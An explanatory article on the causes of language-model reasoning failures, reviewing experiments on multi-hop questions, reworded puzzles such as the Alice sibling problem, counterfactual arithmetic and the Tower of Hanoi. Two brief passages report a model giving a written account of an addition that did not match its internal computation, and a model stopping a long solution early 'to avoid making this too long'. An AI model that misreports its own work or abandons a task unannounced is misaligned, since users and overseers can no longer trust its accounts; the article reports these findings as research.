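# Why language models fail at reasoning tasks: causal internal representation versus data scale

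## The question and the rival explanations

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on an enormous body of writing to predict which piece of text comes next. Most of its uses, from answering questions to writing code, come from that skill. The best models of 2026 solve problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a famous open research problem that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved on its first attempt that May.

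Language models still get some easy problems wrong. A model may solve a word problem but fail it when a name or number is changed. In 2024 most leading models did poorly on the Alice in Wonderland problem, a one-line puzzle about how many sisters Alice's brother has.

Researchers disagree about why language models fail at reasoning tasks. Some attribute the errors to too little data or training and expect them to fade as models grow. Others hold that the model either lacks an internal representation of the problem or has one but does not use it to produce its answer, and relies instead on shortcuts or memorized text. Larger models should make fewer errors on all kinds of problems if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, they could improve on familiar problems and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

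### From tokens to an answer

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the unfinished sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" as its example. Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and his mother's name was Lula, so the right continuation is "Lula". This is a two-hop question because it joins one fact (song to singer) to another (singer to mother). In mathematical notation, it has the form g(f(x)). Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the middle item that the prompt never names.

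Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers and then passes the lists through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the fairly small model Qwen2.5-7B. The list that belongs to one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer makes two additions to it. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the hidden state at "Superstition" can take account of "the singer of". A feed-forward step then works on each token by itself and can add what the model has stored about it. In outline:

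new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model compares the last token's hidden state with every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and outputs a likely token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the layers again to produce the next one.

The model may work out who the singer is, but nothing in this procedure guarantees it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms of multi-step reasoning, describes experiments in which early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to complete the answer. In many of the failures, the bridge entity emerged in too late a layer. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps before producing the next token.

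A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, loosens this limit. Once the model has written "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder", the bridge entity is part of the input and only one hop remains. Each token it writes also adds a pass through all the layers, so a longer text allows more step-by-step computation. According to Pan and colleagues, the gains from chain of thought are large in mathematics and symbolic logic and often negligible on questions that mostly need stored knowledge.

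The steps a model writes out may not match the computation that produced its answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic reports that its model Claude, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Inside the network, the researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other computing its last digit. A chain of thought is therefore useful evidence about a failure but cannot establish what went wrong.

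Models can do a fair amount of reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, with prompts and output constraints that stopped them from writing any reasoning before they answered. GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability on questions that take a person about three minutes. Current models can thus often do the kind of reasoning that fails on two-hop questions.

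### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and unfamiliar problems

In pretraining, an automatic procedure runs the model on a vast amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that define the network, to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining can preserve any internal rule that improves prediction, whether or not the rule follows the logic of the subject. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on worked examples. For a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable solutions and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

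Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning adds. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In some work, the original pretrained model caught up with its reinforcement-trained version once both had many tries per problem, which suggests that the training mostly draws out existing abilities. In other work, the trained model found solutions that the original never produced. These findings could be reconciled by recent experiments on synthetic tasks, in which reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only when earlier training had supplied the basic skills for it to combine. A reasoning model may therefore succeed on a two-hop question because its internal representations are better or because it has learned to write down the intermediate answer.

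Performance also depends on how closely a problem resembles the training examples. A problem is in-distribution if it is like them and out-of-distribution if it differs in some stated way. The difference needs stating because it can be subtle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared inside two-hop training examples. It learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from that group, but stayed near chance on the others, however long it trained. Those other questions were out-of-distribution because their second step used a fact the model had seen only on its own.

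### What counts as a reasoning failure

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define reasoning failures as responses that depart significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. They describe three types. Fundamental failures usually come from the model's architecture and appear across many tasks. Examples include failures on two-hop questions and the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" does not infer "B is A". Application-specific limitations are tied to one domain, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs. Robustness issues occur when a model seems to perform adequately but its performance changes with minor variations in the problem.

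The scheme describes well where failures occur, but it is awkward for finding their causes. Its definition is broad enough to include simple lack of knowledge, since a model whose training data never included Lula's name will also give a factually incorrect answer. The label "fundamental" also presupposes an answer about the cause, which is what is in dispute.

A narrower definition avoids both difficulties. A reasoning failure is a wrong or unstable answer to a problem whose facts and basic operations the model can handle separately. In the running example, a wrong answer to the combined question counts only if the model can correctly say who sang "Superstition" and, when asked separately, name Stevie Wonder's mother. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports the "compositionality gap", which is the share of items where a model gets the combination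 wrong among those where it gets every single hop right. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. The reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation without reasoning training. These models are now well behind the best, but the results show why neither camp could simply claim to be right, since greater size helped only up to a point.

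### Two meanings of "causal"

The phrase "causal representation" has two meanings, and arguments about language models often slide from one to the other.

An internal representation is a pattern in the hidden states that varies with some feature of the problem, such as who the singer is. In one sense, it is causal if altering it changes the answer in the way its content predicts. Anthropic researchers tested this by asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal pattern for "Texas" with the one for "California", the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had merely stored "Austin" as the reply to that question, the swap should not have changed its answer.

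Many patterns fail this test. For example, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports signals in the hidden states that predict when a model's reasoning is going wrong, but four kinds of intervention failed to use those signals to improve the model's answers. There was no sign that the answers depended on the signals.

In the other meaning, a representation is causal because it describes what causes what, for example that rain wets the street but wetting the street does not bring rain. A network can have either kind without the other. The "Texas" pattern drives the answer, but it holds a fact of geography, not a cause or effect. Conversely, a network's hidden states might encode that rain wets streets while its answer to a question about wet streets comes from word associations alone. The dispute over reasoning failures is mainly about whether a representation drives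 the answer. For problems about interventions and physical events, the representation must both describe causes and drive the answer.

### Six explanations of one wrong answer

Suppose a model names Stevie Wonder as the singer of a song and Lula as his mother, but still gives another name when completing the two-hop prompt, which asks for the mother of the song's singer.

A language model may fail at a reasoning task because it lacks scale, meaning that it has too few parameters, too little training text or too little computation spent on training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models trained on a trillion tokens seven short sentences. Three stated people's birth years, three stated that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Nearly every model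 stayed within five points of that, although all of them could repeat a stated year almost perfectly. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters rose to about 50%, which looks like a skill just beginning to form. The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models that could identify a person's friend and give the friend's birthday still could not give "the birthday of X's friend" for people absent from the multi-hop training examples.

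Another possible explanation is that the model has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution without doing the computation the task calls for. Here the rule might be to output the woman's name that appears most often near the song's title, which fails when another woman's name appears there more often. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can correctly answer "United States" because the actress and the country appear together in its training text, or because the country is a frequent answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports a cleaner demonstration. The experimenters planted a signal that agreed with the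 answer throughout training, then removed the correlation at test time. Models trained to write a chain of thought often kept following the signal.

Memorised retrieval is more specific than a shortcut. The model recalls one stored text, or a close match to it, and answers wrongly when the nearest match is about something else. One way to rule out both retrieval and shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts, which no earlier text can have contained. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used this method. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a natural one, so the failure was not a general inability to take two steps, and it seemed to depend on how the models had learned the facts.

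So the representation may be missing or inconsistent. The hidden states may never contain Stevie Wonder where the second hop needs him, or may contain him in a form that later layers cannot use. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of questions that used them as a first step, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. In a quarter to a half of the errors, they gave the country itself. Shi then replaced the hidden state at the bridge with the one the original model produces on reading the new country's name. On Qwen2.5 this raised accuracy from 28% or less to about 55%, slightly above the model's accuracy with facts from its own pretraining, which shows that the second hop already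 worked.

In a readout failure, by contrast, the needed information is in the hidden states but does not reach the answer. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tries to count such cases. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from hidden states, to judge whether a proposed answer was valid, and compared its output with the model's own verdict. The probe was right and the model wrong in 32% of samples, and both were wrong in 18%. Because the model was wrong in half of all samples, a probe guessing at random would have been right where the model was wrong in 25% of samples. Only the seven-point excess over chance is evidence for readout failure.

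A model may also set up a long computation correctly and then make an error while carrying it out. This is less likely in a two-hop question than in one about the birthplace of the singer's mother, or in a hundred-step puzzle. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, a hundred steps in a row succeed only about 37% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm and then makes mistakes when following it. Running the algorithm in an ordinary program interpreter avoids these mistakes. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) likewise concludes that models understand formal rules but fail to execute them. However, part of its evidence comes from another language model's grading of the wrong answers, which is a weak way to distinguish understanding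 from fluent description.

### Why several can be true, and how to tell them apart

One wrong answer can have several of these explanations, because they apply at different points in a model's history. For example, if few passages in the training text join facts, a model can predict that text from which names occur together, without forming a representation of the bridge entity that links the facts. It then answers incorrectly when the names are misleading. This failure involves a lack of data, a shortcut and a missing representation.

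In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the network's lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly. Its upper layers had seen some facts only in isolation, so they had learned to turn a finished representation into an output but not to take a further step from it. More training on the same data did not help. Training the upper layers further on those facts, presented as hidden states, did help, as did a looped design that runs the same layers twice. The model therefore had too little data of a certain kind, but not too little overall.

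A single model can also work differently on different tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) showed a clear trace of the middle item when it translated a word's antonym into Spanish, but none when it gave the birth year of a film's director, even on questions it got right. We therefore can't infer the two-step route from a correct answer, or an error from a missing trace.

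Separating the explanations takes several kinds of test, because most of the explanations predict the same result as another on at least one test. Some tests reword or lengthen the problem, and others compare models of different scales. Probes decode information from the hidden states, and activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another run to see whether the answer changes. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation were the only cause of failure.

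| Explanation | Problem reworded | Problem lengthened | Model grows | Hidden states probed | Hidden states altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data or scale | Errors gather on rare names and phrasings | Accuracy falls, but later in larger models | Errors fade across the board | Bridge entity faint in small models, clear in large ones | Inserting the bridge helps only where the second hop is already learned |
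| Shortcut | Accuracy drops if the new wording removes the cue | Accuracy drops once the cue stops matching the answer | Familiar problems improve, cue-free ones much less | The cue is readable; the bridge may be absent | Changing the cue changes the answer; changing the bridge does not |
| Memorised retrieval | Sharp drop, often to the original problem's answer | Sharp drop when no stored text matches | Gains on published problems, few on new ones | Answer may appear with no bridge before it | Changing the bridge has little effect |
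| Missing or inconsistent representation | Answer depends on whether the wording evokes the bridge | Failure at the first step whose middle item does not form | Gains only if growth also makes the representation form | Bridge absent, or different in form from one context to another | Inserting a well-formed bridge repairs the answer |
| Readout failure | Answer varies while the probe's reading stays the same | Middle items stay readable as answers fail | Distance between probe and answer may persist | Right information present beside a wrong answer | Moving the information to where later layers use it repairs the answer |
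| Error in a long computation | Little change if the number of steps is the same | Steady decline with each added step | Longer problems come within reach | Correct values up to some step, then a wrong one | Correcting the value at that step repairs what follows |

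## Tests that reword the same problem

Rewording a problem is one of the easiest of these tests to run because it needs no access to a model's internals. An experimenter changes the names, numbers or phrasing but keeps the logic and difficulty the same (a structure-preserving variation), then measures how much accuracy changes. A model that represents the problem's structure should do about equally well on every version.

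Most of these experiments start from a template, which is a problem with blanks for the names and numbers, plus a formula for the right answer. A program fills in the blanks, so one template can yield thousands of versions, most of which have never appeared in print.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

The puzzle about Alice's siblings has one of the shortest templates. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If all the children have the same parents, his sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1 regardless of N.

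Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave dozens of models four versions of the puzzle:

| Variation | Alice's siblings, in the order the puzzle lists them | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

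They ran each combination of model, variation and prompt at least 30 times. One prompt asked for a solution, another told the model to think carefully and check its work, and a third allowed only the final number. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had 60 runs per variation. Although it averaged 48%, it was almost never right on variation 3 and almost always right on variation 4, whichever prompt it received. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models of the time stayed below 40% and many never gave a correct answer.

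Could the gap between variations 3 and 4 be luck? If a model answers correctly with probability p, the share of correct answers in n independent runs has a standard error, or typical chance deviation, of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This standard error is largest when p is 0.5. With 60 runs, it is then √(0.25/60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two variations is √2 times as large, about 9 points, so a gap of 90 points is about ten standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap of even four standard errors in fewer than one in ten thousand comparisons.

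The wording does change GPT-4's answers, but the size of the gap may exaggerate how much changes inside the model. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to 0.1. At that setting, a model outputs its most likely token nearly every time. Suppose the answer depends on one token, and the model gives the right one a probability of 55% and the wrong one 45%. It will then output the right one 88% of the time, but only 12% of the time if the two probabilities are swapped. A small shift in the probabilities can therefore look like the difference between competence and incompetence. Nezhurina and colleagues report that the main pattern held at other settings, which makes this less of a concern.

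A model might also fail because it can't handle family relations or addition at all. To rule this out, the experimenters wrote three control problems that keep the opening about Alice and change only the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is N, and finding it takes a grasp of the family but no arithmetic.
- How many siblings does Alice have? This takes one addition, N + M.
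- How many girls are there in total? The answer is M + 1, as in the original, and the model has to count Alice as a girl.

Models that had done very badly on the original did well on all three controls, and the swings between variations mostly disappeared. The third control is the most informative because, in variation 3, it has the same opening sentence as the original and the same correct answer, 5. The models could read that sentence and count the girls in it, but they could not reliably count the sisters from the brother's position, where Alice is one of them. Their errors on the original therefore count as reasoning failures.

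Variations 3 and 4 differ both in their numbers and in whether brothers or sisters come first, so either change could be responsible for GPT-4's swing. A harder version of the puzzle, about two overlapping circles of colleagues, avoids this problem because only one number in it changes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B still swung widely on it, so word order can't fully explain the swings in those models. The original puzzle is also ambiguous because Alice might have half-siblings. Nezhurina and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a version about friends, which states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and with nobody outside the group, and the swings persisted.

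### After the puzzle became public

The original puzzle came out in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June, solved all four variations almost every time, and did equally well when Bob took Alice's place. It did badly on a version that had not yet been published, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother. In one instance, Alice has 3 sisters, Bob has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, because Bob is also her brother.

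Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into the model's training data. To test whether leakage could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored near zero, on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% on most of the variations. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still failed on the version with both Alice and Bob.

The experiment shows that leakage could produce this pattern, but not that it did so in Claude's case. The puzzle and the model were released only about a month apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored close to 40% on a much harder version about cousins, where GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus stayed below 20%, and copies of the simple puzzle would not obviously help with that version. The fine-tuned Llama result is firmer, and shows that a model can be stable across every variation of one template yet have learned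 nothing that carries over to a closely related problem.

Reasoning models did better than conventional ones. On the version about friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%. s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only about a thousand worked chains of thought, reached 70%. Even the largest conventional models averaged below 20% across the three versions chosen to limit leakage. The reasoning models' scores still varied widely from one variation to the next, and scores on harder tests did not predict which models would do well. One 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek's reasoning text, scored 94% on a set of competition problems and 0.3% on the friends puzzle.

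OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the steadiest and solved the cousins version nearly every time. Its accuracy on the colleagues version ranged from under 60% to over 80% across variations, which Nezhurina and colleagues take as evidence that even the strongest models were not robust. This is much weaker evidence than the GPT-4 result. With 30 runs per variation, the minimum in the study, the standard error of such a difference is about 12 points. A gap of a little over 20 points could be chance, especially between the lowest and highest of six variations. The colleagues puzzle is also easy to misread, because the reader has to notice that the woman who belongs to both circles is already among Alice's M female colleagues.

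### Changed numbers, irrelevant facts and unfamiliar rules

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They made a second set by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

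The results for six of the 25 models, as percentages of correct answers, show how different the two changes are:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

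Changing the names and numbers lowered accuracy only slightly. Most of the loss came from the numbers, since accuracy stayed close to its original level when only names changed. Even these small drops are statistically doubtful. The original score is based on just 100 questions, so a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points is hardly larger than that. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the test their critics prefer, which accounts for this uncertainty. GPT-4o's accuracy did not drop, so by 2024 that model was no longer sensitive to new numbers in grade-school problems.

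The irrelevant clauses caused far larger losses, too large for the choice of statistical test to matter. These losses are harder to interpret, though, because an added clause can change a problem's difficulty without changing its logic, and some of the clauses are ambiguous. One question gives the prices of 10 loaves and 10 muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person could reasonably assume that a teacher who mentions a donation wants it counted, and o1-preview and o1-mini both included it in their calculations. Ambiguity does not explain other errors, such as o1-preview's answer to a question about what Liam should pay now for school supplies. The question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and the model calculated last year's total of $261.90 instead of the current $291.

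Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave the models eight worked versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, before asking the version that contained it. Some models scored about the same as before, but some weaker models improved a great deal. If the models were simply copying the nearest example, all of them should have improved, since the examples showed the correct steps.

The other study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), tested language models on 11 familiar tasks and on "counterfactual" versions with changed rules. The changed versions included addition in bases other than ten, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. Addition in base nine follows the same procedure of adding columns and carrying as in base ten, but the digits run from 0 to 8 and a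 carry is worth nine, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base ten and 38.6% in base nine.

To test whether a model had overlooked the instruction to use base nine, the experimenters asked it to name the number after a given one. GPT-4 passed this comprehension check 90% of the time. On the chess task it passed every check, but its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

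Difficulty alone does not explain the order of the results, although these versions may be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base eleven needs an extra digit and that sums in base nine are longer on average. But all the models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers often use, than in nine and eleven, which are closer to ten but rare. Among altered tunings for guitar chords, GPT-4 also did best with the one guitarists use most. Accuracy followed how common a rule is in writing, which suggests that the training data influenced the results.

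People might also do worse under unfamiliar rules. Wu and colleagues accept that this can happen when people have little time, but hypothesize that most could apply the new rule if they had enough. They did not test this. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly say that changing the names in a problem would not affect a pupil who understood the mathematics. This is plausible, but they did not measure it either. The results still show that the models' skill in base ten did not fully transfer to base nine, but without human scores on the same versions, we can't conclude that the models were less consistent than people.

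Some of the ability did transfer, or was easy to restore. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base nine and 99.9% in base eight. The examples didn't change its parameters, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to add in those bases. Across several tasks, versions that were easier under the usual rules were also easier under the new ones. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that a single model can both reason and recite.

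### Searching for the hardest versions

Random sampling from a template can make a model look more robust than it is, because the versions that cause trouble may be rare. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, therefore search for them. The name stands for logic-preserving difficulty scaling. Their method first needs a measure of how hard a version is for a particular model, and they take it from the model's own hidden states. They average the hidden states over all the tokens of a response, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and compare this average, h, with those of 200 responses to versions that the model answered correctly. The score is

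(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the mean of the 200 correct responses and Σ describes how they vary. A response scores high if it departs from the correct ones in a direction in which they rarely differ among themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B on the grade-school templates, a wrong response had a higher score than a right one 80% of the time.

The search starts from one version and changes one blank at a time, such as a name or number. A rough score based on the question alone eliminates most candidates. The model answers the rest, the search keeps the 16 with the highest scores, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's median accuracy on the remaining versions was zero.

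Across all the versions the search explored, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell 17.6% relative to the original questions, compared with 9.7% on versions picked at random. Qwen 2.5 72B's fell 9.0%, compared with 2.2%, so random testing would have suggested that rewording barely affected the larger model. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell only 2.3% under the search, so models of similar size can differ considerably. On the hardest twentieth of the versions, however, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell to 42%.

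These are worst-case figures, because the method searches for versions that produce unusual responses, and unusual responses are often wrong. The versions also share the same logic but differ in difficulty. When Mondorf and colleagues read a sample of responses, those with middling scores typically contained small arithmetic slips, and only those with high scores tended to go badly wrong. Part of the loss may therefore come from awkward numbers rather than from misunderstanding the problem.

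They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on versions it had got wrong, then tested it on templates that were not in the training set. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 73% when the training versions came from the easiest third, and to 83% when they came from the hardest third. The number of parameters did not change, and the gain extended to problems with a different logic, so more data of the right kind removed a good part of the failure. The training could have improved the model's arithmetic, its representation of the problems, or both, so the result does not show which of these had been missing.

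The models in that study date from 2024. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on olympiad problems. These results are groundwork for a competition to predict, from a model's internals, whether it will still solve a problem after such changes. GPT-5.2 solved one geometry problem 100% of the time in its original form and 60% of the time after rewording. Typing errors in another problem cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. Qwen3.5's accuracy on a third problem fell from 60% to 20% with new names, 20% with an irrelevant fact, 30% with typing errors and 10% when the same mathematics appeared in a different setting.

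The organisers present these as examples of what their templates can do, so they are not typical results. They also don't state how many runs each figure is based on. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, which is consistent with ten runs each. With ten runs, the standard error of Gemini's drop would be about 22 points, so its fall of 30 could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's fall of 40 points would be a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive for a single comparison but less so for one chosen because it was striking. Qwen3.5's results are more persuasive together than individually, because four different changes all lowered its accuracy. However, they share one baseline, and the model was already unreliable on the original problem.

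The largest drops in the set, from 100% to 10% for both Qwen3.5 and the smaller Qwen3-8B, came when the organisers removed a premise so that the problem had no solution, then checked whether the model noticed. Answering anyway is a serious mistake, but it is not a failure on a structure-preserving variation, because removing the premise changes the problem's structure.

The newer results concern much harder mathematics than the older ones. By late 2024 the best models could easily solve grade-school problems when the numbers were changed, and o1-preview could solve the problem about Alice's cousins. The failures reported for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are on problems that most adults could not solve. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so they cannot show whether those models have the same weaknesses.

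### What an unstable answer says about its cause

When a model's accuracy changes with the wording of a problem, the method it used on one version does not carry over reliably to the next. Several quite different faults would have that effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they take their results as support for the view that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason in a formal sense.

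On the variations of the Alice puzzle that models found hard, their most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters, which is 4 in variation 3 (4 sisters and 1 brother). A shortcut, memorised retrieval or an inconsistent representation could each explain this answer. With a shortcut, the model would simply repeat the number next to "sisters". With memorised retrieval, it would retrieve a similar riddle in which the person asked about is not the speaker's brother and nobody needs adding. With an inconsistent representation, it might build the set of the brother's sisters but include Alice only for some wordings, and get 4 when it leaves her out.

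The results across variations rule out only the simplest of these accounts, that the model always repeats the number of sisters. Such a model would fail on every variation, but GPT-4 was almost always right on variation 4. If GPT-4 used that shortcut, something else must have overridden it on that variation. A model that sometimes uses the shortcut and sometimes a sound method would have much the same accuracies as one that forms a representation of the problem only some of the time. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the hidden states represent Alice as one of her brother's sisters when the answer is wrong, and whether editing them to do so corrects the answer.

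Too little training data may also explain the failures. Models do better in common number bases and improve after fine-tuning on hard versions of a problem, which suggests that exposure matters. But exposure can also make answers stable for the wrong reason. The fine-tuned Llama learned to solve the problem about Alice's family, then failed when Bob was added to the family.

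## Tests that make the same problem longer

Experimenters can make a problem longer by adding steps while keeping the rules and the method of solution the same. The longer version is harder to solve from memory than a reworded one. A model that has learned the method should keep applying it correctly, apart from occasional slips, while one that has memorised short solutions should fail once the problem is longer than any of them.

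The Tower of Hanoi puzzle suits this kind of test. It has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

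Each extra disk roughly doubles the work but needs no new idea. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

In the best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

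The tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with the conventional model DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each problem size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained even one illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest ones, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened to most reasoning models by about nine disks. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop in length was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini.

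In another experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models cannot reliably follow logical steps. It is also evidence that the models' main problem was not a missing algorithm, because if it had been, supplying one should have helped. Checker Jumping is a less informative test than Hanoi because its algorithm tries moves and backs out of dead ends, which takes many more steps than the solution contains.

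Puzzles that took more moves were not always harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and went wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest the reason is that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. That seems doubtful for three pairs and a two-person boat, which is the classic version of the puzzle. A simpler explanation is that each crossing requires the model to choose among several groups of people and check both banks, whereas a fixed rule gives every move in Hanoi.

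### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Some reported failures came from the experiment's design. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, so at most five pairs could cross.

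Lawsen also argued that the longest solutions would not fit into the output. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. But eight disks need only about 2,600, and Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they ran out of space. He suggested instead that the models ended their answers early. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

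Stopping early would explain incomplete solutions but not illegal moves. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in a ten-disk solution typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. The collapse remained after they removed the impossible puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, because it had begun at seven or eight disks in Hanoi and at three pairs in River Crossing.

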